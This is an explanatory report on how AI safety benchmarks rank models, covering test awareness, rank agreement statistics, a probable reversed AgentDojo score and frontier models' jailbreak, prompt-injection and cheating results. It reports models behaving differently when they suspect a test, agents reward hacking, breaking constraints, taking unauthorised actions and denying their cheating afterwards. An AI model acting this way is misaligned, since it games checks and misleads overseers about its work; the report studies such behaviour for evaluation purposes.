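Model A is less safe in real use but looks safer in the test. If model B also suspected 60% of the tests, its measured rate would be 4.4%, which would correctly rank it as the safer model. Both measured rates would still be too low, and the gap between the models would shrink from 2 points to 0.8.

Testers can count how often a model says it may be in a test, but they can't correct a ranking from that count alone. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour. To estimate u and v, testers would need to give every model the same task in versions that look more and less like a test, and compare how each model behaves across them.

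Bias from test awareness should be smallest in jailbreak tests, because a tester's harmful request looks much like a real attacker's. A model that treats one as a test will probably treat the other the same way. Tests that place an agent in an invented company are more prone to this bias, because odd details that a real office wouldn't contain can reveal that the company is invented.

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. The Claude models that entered real systems in Anthropic's four incidents had instructions describing a simulation. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In that case, v is higher than u, and the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. The fictional blackmail scenarios could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, because one model may recognise the fiction and behave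 well for the tester, while another may play along with the plot.

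## Whether safety benchmarks agree on which models are safer

If several imperfect benchmarks rank the same models in the same order, a buyer has good reason to trust that order. The degree of this agreement is called rank concordance. Studies of safety benchmarks have mostly found weak or inconsistent agreement, but one of the most discouraging results may come from a benchmark that the researchers scored backwards.

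### Measuring agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. For three or more, researchers often use Kendall's W, which starts by adding up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. The more the benchmarks agree, the more these sums differ, because the same models rank near the top each time and the same models rank near the bottom.

Suppose three benchmarks rank three models, with 1 as the safest:

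| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

With m benchmarks and n models, and no ties,

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. The average here is 6, so S = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and W = 96 ÷ 216, or 0.44. Identical rankings would give a W of 1, and equal totals would give 0.

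A W of 0.44 sounds like moderate agreement, but unrelated rankings don't average 0. They average 1 ÷ m, which is 0.33 for three benchmarks, and three random rankings of three models would agree at least as well as these 36% of the time. W can also be converted into the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks:

average correlation = (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

In the example this is only 0.17.

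### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Two benchmarks can disagree because they send different requests or because they score the responses differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separates these effects by scoring the responses to each of five benchmarks' prompts with all five benchmarks' scorers, which makes 25 combinations. A scorer here means the judge model together with its instructions, scale and cut-off. The five benchmarks are HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions, which all base their categories of harm on major AI providers' usage policies.

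The study covered 13 open-weight models. Four were standard chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Three were versions altered to remove refusals, and six were popular versions with further training, some of it in medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer, so differences between scorers couldn't come from variation in the model's answers.

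On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, flagged 97% of the responses. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, flagged about 12% of the same responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out when they compared rankings, because a scorer that flags nearly everything can't show which models are safer.

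Changing the scorer affected models' unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive".

JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 14.2 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict rule, though a scorer that flags few responses also has less room to vary. HarmEval's prompts produced the most disagreement between scorers. Its developers used a toxicity filter to select offensively worded prompts, which don't necessarily have a clear right answer.

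Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the models under each combination. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. The ranks of the models in between varied much more. One finance model's ranks spanned nine positions out of 13, and another finance model and a medical one each spanned six. For two such models, the choice of benchmark could determine which one a buyer judges safer.

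### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on privacy

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how well different benchmarks' rankings matched, then compared that with how well the same benchmark's rankings matched across categories. If "privacy" means the same thing everywhere, two benchmarks' privacy rankings should resemble each other more than a benchmark's privacy ranking resembles its own ranking for, say, malware. These are the average rank correlations for seven of the ten categories:

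| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud did best on this comparison, but only by 0.029, which is too small to mean much with 13 models. For both fraud and malware, the benchmarks agree with each other fairly well, and about as well as each benchmark agrees with itself. The important result is the large gaps for privacy, political campaigning and hate, where the benchmark used predicts the ranking better than the harm it was supposed to measure.

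The prompts on which scorers disagreed most help explain this. Some asked how a data breach can expose private information, and scorers differed on whether a general explanation counts as harmful or only usable instructions do. Others drew a refusal followed by a discussion of the topic, which a scorer looking for any ethical concern may flag and one with a stricter definition of harm will pass. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched categories by their labels, so the "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may have tested different behaviours.

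### How far this carries to frontier models

The exact figures shouldn't be applied to Claude or GPT, because the models tested were small and the judges (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and ChatGLM2-6B) were old. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also didn't treat cyber attacks or biological weapons as separate risk domains, and they tested the models without any company's filters.

On plainly worded requests, frontier models may well be harder to rank than these 13. The models that consistently ranked at the bottom had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals, and no frontier company sells such a model as its flagship. Better-behaved models tend to have similar scores near the top. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the hostile prompts in a set that Anthropic published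 in 2022. When models are that close, a small change in scoring can reorder them.

Frontier models can differ much more under attack. FAR.AI's jailbreak results for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 were so far apart that a sensible scorer would be very unlikely to reverse their order. The choice of scorer probably still affects the ranking of models with closer results, since Zhang changed the order of current models too by rewording a judge's instructions.

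### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

A 2026 survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks seems at first to show that the problem is just as bad among frontier models. The researchers compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. They concluded that different benchmarks lead to contradictory judgments about safety.

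The benchmarks were:

- AgentHarm, in which a user asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks;
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection;
- ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target.

These are the results for seven of the models. A higher percentage means the model is less safe. The last column shows what the AgentDojo results would be if the published ones are the wrong way round.

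| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | AgentDojo, as published | AgentDojo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 0% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 0% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 0% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 0% | 25% | 97% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 42% | 16% | 92% | 8% |
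| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 2% | 67% | 40% | 60% |

InjecAgent, one of the four benchmarks, contributes almost nothing to W because nearly all the models tie on it, and ties can't confirm or contradict another benchmark's ranking. Ten of the 12 models had no failures. Llama 4 did badly, but the researchers had to leave it out of the calculation because it hadn't completed AgentHarm. Among the remaining 11 models, the only difference on InjecAgent is Grok's single failure in 50 attempts.

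The W of 0.10 is also suspiciously low. W averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, and by the formula above, 0.10 means an average correlation of −0.2. With 11 models that could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if one benchmark's scale were reversed.

### A probable scoring error

The AgentDojo column doesn't match the others. In the published results, hidden instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Grok 4.20, the worst model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, was the safest. The three models that supposedly failed every AgentDojo case passed every InjecAgent case.

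The researchers calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which is correct only if a high security score means the agent resisted. They appear to have used the version of the benchmark in Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made AI tests, whose documentation is ambiguous about what a high score means. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* defines security as whether the agent avoided carrying out the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite.

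In AgentDojo's original design, the security check tests whether the attacker's goal has been met, so a positive result means the attack succeeded. *SPA* (2026), which uses AgentDojo to test a defence for agents, interprets the check the same way. When CAISI used the benchmark, it likewise counted an agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. If the security score in the 12-model study was the share of attacks that succeeded, subtracting it from one gave the share that failed.

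Other injection tests make a 100% success rate hard to believe. Inspect Evals reports that a standard public attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against GPT-4o, both much older models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate was 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, the direct predecessor of Opus 4.6. To reach 100%, the hijacked agent would also have to complete every one of the attacker's tasks, some of which take several steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 83.3% of its user's ordinary tasks even when nobody was attacking it. A rate of 0% is much easier to reach, because the model only has to refuse every malicious instruction.

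The researchers tried to explain the strange result by suggesting that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. As support, they pointed out that the models ranked in much the same order in each of AgentDojo's main work settings. But the order would be just as consistent if every setting had the same scoring error.

The reversal isn't certain. Llama 4 Maverick's AgentDojo rate would be 8% if reversed, which doesn't fit neatly with its being by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent. The researchers released their scripts and result summaries but not the full transcripts. Rerunning a few AgentDojo cases and reading what the agents did would show whether the rates were reversed.

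If the scores are reversed, Grok 4.20 is the worst model on three of the four benchmarks and second worst on InjecAgent. The study's strongest correlation, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, also changes sign. The published value (Kendall's tau) was −0.53, which suggested that models that resist injection are more likely to break rules. Reversing one of the rankings makes it +0.53. Neither value is statistically significant after correcting for the six benchmark pairs compared.

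Reversing AgentDojo has a larger effect on W. Calculated from the published table with the usual correction for ties, W is about 0.19, higher than the reported 0.10, perhaps because the researchers handled ties differently. Reversing AgentDojo raises it to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), so the same data would show significant agreement between the benchmarks instead of none.

However, most of that agreement is about Grok. The other ten models all tie on InjecAgent, so only three benchmarks can rank them. Among these ten models, W for the three benchmarks is about 0.48, compared with an average of 0.33 for unrelated rankings, and the p-value is about 0.17. Even with the probable error corrected, the study gives good evidence that Grok did worse than the other models but little evidence about how the others rank.

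### Why benchmarks disagree

Safety benchmarks seem to agree less on how models rank than capability benchmarks do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models more consistently than those labelled with the same safety concept. The researchers don't take this as evidence that safety benchmarks are badly made, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions. Benchmarks can disagree because they cover different harms, measure the same harm in different ways, or have results affected by chance.

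Gemini 3.1 Pro's results illustrate how benchmarks can disagree when they measure different harms. It carried out few harmful tasks for users on AgentHarm, but on ODCV-Bench it broke constraints in 45% of runs, second only to Grok. The gap between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 on ODCV-Bench is far too large to be due to chance. Both benchmarks can be right, since a model may refuse to help a criminal and still break constraints to meet a sales target. This kind of disagreement undermines an overall ranking that averages the two benchmarks, but not the separate rankings, so buyers can avoid the problem by using the ranking for the harm that matters to them. Differences in the harms measured may largely explain the median correlation of 0.22 that Wang and colleagues found between agent-safety benchmarks, though they had too few models to tell.

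When two models have close scores, their ranking may be due to chance, but more testing can fix this. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 failed 2 of 50 tasks and GLM-5.1 failed 6, and the margins of error overlap. If the true failure rates are 4% and 12%, a tester would need about 180 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More items can even distinguish models on a benchmark where nearly all of them do well. On the 1,000-item Anthropic set, a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe responses, while a score of 99.9% means 1.

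When models differ widely, a benchmark needs only a few of its items to reproduce its full ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 17 randomly chosen HarmBench requests ranked ten models in nearly the same order as the full set of 400, with an average correlation of 0.92. Chance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason benchmarks disagree about a varied group of models. However, a benchmark can rank models consistently and still measure the wrong thing.

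A standard formula from psychological testing helps to separate chance from real disagreement:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

Here a and b are the reliabilities of the two rankings, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself using new items. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results, a benchmark's privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.685 with its rankings for other harms. Even if those other rankings were perfectly reliable, the privacy ranking would need a reliability of at least 0.685², or about 0.47, to reach that correlation. Two such privacy rankings should then have a correlation of at least 0.47 if they measured the same thing, but the actual figure was 0.290. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over 13 models, but it suggests that the benchmarks define privacy failures differently.

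Disagreement between benchmarks that test the same harm undermines a ranking most, because a buyer who has already specified the harm still gets two answers. Adding more test items won't help, since that only makes each benchmark's own result more precise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the order of 26 small models varied between five safety test suites, and also depended on how the researchers treated responses labelled "ambiguous". The paper argues that benchmarks are not useful for decisions if they rank models inconsistently on the same or similar aspects of safety. That standard is reasonable for two tests of prompt injection, but not for a test of prompt injection and a test of hate speech.

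Even two versions of one benchmark can give different results. The original AgentDojo leaderboard gives GPT-4o an attack success rate of 47.7%, while the Inspect version gives 31.4% for nominally the same attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does much better than GPT-4o in both, so their ranking is the same. But a difference of 16 points could easily reverse the ranking of two models with closer scores, especially if someone took one model's score from the leaderboard and the other's from Inspect.

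A high W is also weaker evidence if the benchmarks use the same judge, because they then share its mistakes. When two tests of the same harm disagree, as AgentDojo and InjecAgent did about GPT-5.4, a W calculated over all the tests can't show which one is wrong, so someone has to read the responses on which they differ.

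## Whether the reputations of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and open-weight models hold up

The common view in late 2026 is that Claude and GPT models resist misuse best, Gemini is uneven, Grok is weak and open-weight models are weakest. That summary comes from headlines and company grades, not a survey of buyers. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. Whitehead's headline about the tracker Cawley covered ended "With Open Models Faring Worst". The Future of Life Institute's July scorecard lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first, with xAI and DeepSeek further down.

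### Results for named versions

The table below covers 18 models. The universal jailbreaks are those Timm and colleagues found for FAR.AI in July 2026, out of 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks. F5 Labs published the CASI scores on 6 August, or on 6 July where marked. They are out of 100, and higher is better. The last two columns give misuse and cheating rates from the tracker that Gray Swan launched on 1 December, and lower is better in both. The misuse rates are for single attempts, and some of the cheating rates are as Faisal reported them.

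| Model | Universal jailbreaks | CASI | Chemical / biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 94.68 | – | 14.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 98.01 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 89.67 (July) | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 1.4% / 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 2.3% / 3.3% | 1.1% |
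| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 90.56 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 78.47 (July) | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | 5.7% / 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | – | – | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | – | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | – | 50.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (open-weight) | – | 94.65 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | – | 93.18 | – | – |

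Only four rows combine results from two operators, which is too few for a useful rank correlation.

### How far the rankings agree

F5 Labs' July tables for CASI and for ARS, its score for resistance to automated attackers, have seven models in common. To compare two rankings of n models, Spearman's rank correlation uses d, the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1.

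| Model | CASI | ARS | CASI rank | ARS rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 98.26 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 94.61 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.67 | 94.29 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.68 | 91.58 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.47 | 88.97 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 77.11 | 89.94 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76.08 | 88.22 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The d² column adds up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 336 = 0.96. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would agree this closely only about once in 700 times.

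July's figure of 0.96 probably overstates the agreement between the two scores. F5 Labs shows only the top ten for each score, so a model that does well on one and badly on the other drops out of the comparison. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, was sixth on CASI in July but doesn't appear in the ARS table. In August only four models were in both tables, and their ρ was exactly 0. Four models are too few to show that the agreement had disappeared, but the result is a reason not to rely on July's figure. Both scores also come from the same company and the same red-teaming product.

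A comparison with a separate tester's results would be more convincing. Deniz and colleagues in Qatar used an adaptive attack to test five models that also have CASI scores, assuming the "Gemini Flash" in F5 Labs' March notes is Gemini 3 Flash. The CASI scores come from different months.

| Model | Adaptive attacks resisted | CASI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 88.06 (May 2026) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 98.32 (May 2026) |
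| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 85.80 (January 2026) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 23% | 80.69 (October 2025) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 56.77 (March 2026) |

The two testers disagree only about the order of the top two models, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.90. But Qwen3.5-27B's CASI score fell to 77.09 in June, and using that score moves the model from second place to fourth and lowers ρ to 0.40. The May scores are the fairer choice, because every model that stayed in the table scored lower in June. Still, the correlation isn't solid evidence, because one month's update can cut it by more than half.

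Deniz and colleagues also tested how stable their overall ranking was by reranking the models under six sets of priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights. Reputations such as "Claude is strong" and "Grok is weak" are claims about tiers, so they are more likely to be right than a claim that one model is second and another third.

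### Claude and GPT

The evidence for Claude and GPT is strongest on weapons and hacking. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four Claude and GPT models it tested. In Gray Swan's November contest, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break.

On F5 Labs' broader mix of attacks, Claude's record is better than GPT's. A Claude model ranked first on CASI in all ten distinct monthly tables from October 2025 to August 2026. GPT-5.5, which had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, scored 78.47 in July, below two open-weight models, and GPT-5.6 Terra also scored below two open-weight models in August. The F5 Labs and FAR.AI results can both be right, since OpenAI may have put most of its effort into the few dangerous subjects that FAR.AI tested.

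The Qatar results provide another counterexample. Qwen3.5-27B resisted an average of 99.5% of attacks across the three jailbreak tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 98.5%. A mid-sized open-weight model can evidently match a small Claude model, though the gap is too small to put Qwen ahead.

Neither company's reputation extends to privacy. GPT-5 mini, which topped Deniz and colleagues' overall ranking, scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor but 21.7 points lower on privacy. In most of the model families they examined, the newer generation was worse at privacy but better at other things.

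The evidence therefore supports the reputation only for some harms. The reputation holds for help with weapons and hacking, at least against the fixed attacks FAR.AI used. For other kinds of misuse, the evidence supports it well for Claude but unevenly for GPT.

### Gemini

The evidence supports calling Gemini "uneven." F5 Labs scored Gemini 3 at around 50 in December 2025, up from the low 40s for earlier versions, and Gemini 3 Pro at 64.44 in March, when a model needed about 86 to reach the top ten. In July, FAR.AI cheaply got past Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards. By November, only about 6% of single attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon, though OpenAI's newest models still did better.

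The newest Gemini models are among the best at resisting prompt injection. Faisal reports that the order on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark is close to the reverse of its order on cheating, with Google near the top. PromptArmor, a security company, advertises *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is promoting its own test, but the claim also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in the other benchmarks the company knew of.

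### Grok

Grok's reputation for weakness also holds up only for some harms. Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks of the four flagships FAR.AI compared, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. The exception was biology, where Grok 4.5 resisted the kind of expert attack that had worked on Grok 4.3. xAI can evidently strengthen a model against a particular kind of misuse, but hadn't yet done so for chemistry or hacking.

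Another exception is harder to interpret. F5 Labs had once given Grok 3 a score of 17.94, among the lowest it had recorded. In April 2026 it gave Grok 4.20 a score of 89.61, placing it sixth, ahead of one of OpenAI's smaller models. F5 Labs said it was unclear whether the model's behaviour had changed for good or xAI had only rewritten the model's standing instructions, which the company could change again. The same version did by far the worst on AgentHarm in the survey of agent benchmarks, although anyone who saw only F5's table would have thought that xAI had largely fixed the problem.

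### Open-weight models

The best evidence against open-weight models comes from Scale AI. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September test of six models using 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of hacking ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

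One open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every proprietary frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. With so many prompts, chance can't explain the gap. Oathout and colleagues conclude that open-weight models in general answer much of what frontier models refuse, but they give a figure for only one open-weight model, which they don't name. That model could be typical or unusually bad.

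Open-weight models vary too much for one example to show whether their reputation holds up. On CASI in August, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra was effectively tied with Claude Opus 5, trailing it by 0.03 points. In March, F5 Labs gave Z.ai's GLM-5 a score of 37.56. The open-weight models in Arena's test of agents also differed widely. Even models from the same company can differ widely. Another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was the easiest to break in Gray Swan's November contest.

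NVIDIA's model also did badly on prompt injection. Faisal reports that attacks succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which can't be a simple count because 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number. The figure is more likely the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, that would be about 17% per attempt. Gray Swan is building more benchmarks with NVIDIA, so the poor result is some reassurance that the partnership didn't bias the results in NVIDIA's favor.

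Whitehead's headline also needs correcting on cheating. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's table did poorly, cheating in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot among their makers, but adds that two proprietary models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse.

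The evidence doesn't support ranking open-weight models as the weakest, because although some are weak, others score as well as Claude. The reputation is accurate when an attacker has the skill to alter a model, because no developer can keep safeguards in place once someone has downloaded the weights. Artificial Analysis' index can't settle the ranking, since it tests open-weight models without filters and proprietary models with them.

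### Whether refusing misuse predicts good conduct as an agent

Agents cheat, or "reward hack" in Gray Swan's term, when they exploit a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Reputations for refusing misuse appear at first to carry over well to cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and a Grok model cheated second most. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon also rank in the same order on chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating.

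The result is an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario can add up to 4 percentage points. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored. The 3.3-point gap between those two and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come from a single scenario. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is uncertain too, so it isn't clear that Opus 5.5 is better than Neon.

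The results at the bottom of the table are much firmer, because no single odd scenario could produce rates that high. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%, and Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13.

Some models near the top are exceptions too. Claude Opus 5 resisted F5's jailbreak attacks well but cheated in 14.1% of runs, more often than Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer relying on Anthropic's reputation for resisting misuse would have expected Claude to cheat less often than Gemini.

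Britain's AISI also got a different order from Gray Swan when it compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports the results of 475 runs per model on hacking exercises with set rules:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
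| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |

The two Claude models average 8.5% and the three GPT models 12.7%. If the runs were independent, that difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, although the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 alone easily could. In Gray Swan's test, the GPT models cheated less than the Claude models. OpenAI may have improved its models between July and November, or Claude may behave relatively better in hacking exercises than in office tasks. The two tests had no model in common, so they can't show which explanation is right.

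AISI's finding about honesty is worse for both companies. When it asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents from both companies had also taken unauthorised actions online in a British evaluation. A lower rate of cheating than rivals does not rule out conduct that would get an employee sacked.

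Prompt injection does not fit the pattern at all, because Google's newest models resist it well but lag on cheating and misuse. A reputation for refusing misuse predicts fairly well which models cheat most, but it poorly predicts how the better models rank on cheating and does not predict resistance to prompt injection.

### How long a reputation lasts

All four flagship models that FAR.AI ranked in July had successors by December. How well the July results apply to the new versions depends on how much each developer's models change between releases.

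It is safer to compare model versions within one monthly CASI table, because differences between months mix changes in the models with changes in the test. In the March 2026 table, Claude Sonnet's score rose with every release, from 87.72 for version 3.7 to 95.40 for 4, 96.45 for 4.5 and 96.93 for 4.6. The October 2025 table shows an earlier decline, from 91.22 for Sonnet 3.5 to 84.91 for Sonnet 3.7.

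The scores of OpenAI's models have moved more. In January, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were within a point of each other, and GPT-5.2 was 11.4 points ahead of GPT-5.1. That gain was more than twice the remaining gap between GPT-5.2 and the best Claude model. GPT-5.5 entered the June table at 65.35, below both of the smaller GPT-5.4 models. A month later it had gained 13 points, while neither of those smaller models had moved by as much as 1.5. An easier test should have raised all three scores, so either OpenAI changed something about GPT-5.5 or the model happened to be better at resisting that month's new attacks.

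Cheating rates can change just as fast. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, so a claim about cheating by "Gemini 4" is too broad.

Model size within a family doesn't consistently predict the score either. In all four monthly CASI tables from October to January, GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5 Mini, and Mini beat the full GPT-5. In April, the full GPT-5.4 was 4.4 points ahead of its Mini version, which was slightly ahead of Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest current Claude model, has led the table several times.

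Small models can also lose protections when developers train them to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. Deniz and colleagues found that robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture when training relied on another model's outputs and skipped the step that corrects a model on its own. Buyers usually can't tell from a model's name how its developer trained it.

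## What a safety ranking can support

A safety ranking is usually an accurate record of what happened in one test. It is less reliable as evidence about anything the test didn't cover, such as a different kind of harm or a more patient attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a framework for deciding when a difference between two attack success rates is evidence that one model is safer.

### What a rate is supposed to measure

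The framework begins with an analogy to a clinical trial in which doctors randomly assign patients to a standard treatment or a new one. Three years later, 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. Those survival rates are facts about the patients in the trial. Saying the new treatment would help other people is an inference, and its strength depends on how many patients took part and how closely they resemble the people who will receive it. Calling the new treatment better also involves a judgment that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost.

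Suppose the doctors had compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison, because more people survive two years than three on any treatment. Jailbreak researchers have made the same kind of mistake by comparing results from one attempt per request with the best result from several hundred attempts.

To avoid it, testers should first write down a threat model, which has three parts:

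- the success criteria, a rule that says which responses count as harmful;
- the goal distribution, meaning the harmful requests that matter and how common each kind is;
- the conditions, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and what access and information the attacker has.

Together these define a true probability of success against each model. Testers can only estimate it, because they have just a sample of the relevant requests and a judge that makes mistakes.

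Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires the underlying probabilities to be the same kind of quantity and relevant to the claim. Measurement validity requires the measured rates to estimate those probabilities well.

Poorly chosen requests can undermine a safety test's validity. One study reported that a jailbreak got OpenAI's older models to break the company's rules on political activities over 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one whose answer would clearly break the rules, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed.

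A poor judge can distort a ranking just as much. In another study they cite, a simple rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. More attempts would have made all four figures more precise without showing which judge was right. Using the same judge for both models doesn't ensure a fair comparison either, since its error rates can differ between them.

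### Which claims need the most evidence

A test that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, argue that a conclusion needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably also solve textbook linear algebra problems. The same result is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

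The easiest AI safety claim to support is that a model can fail in a particular way. One harmful response is enough, provided somebody competent has confirmed that it is harmful. The tester doesn't need a second model, a random sample or a success rate. The Government Accountability Office met this standard when it obtained attack plans from four chatbots and had experts help assess them.

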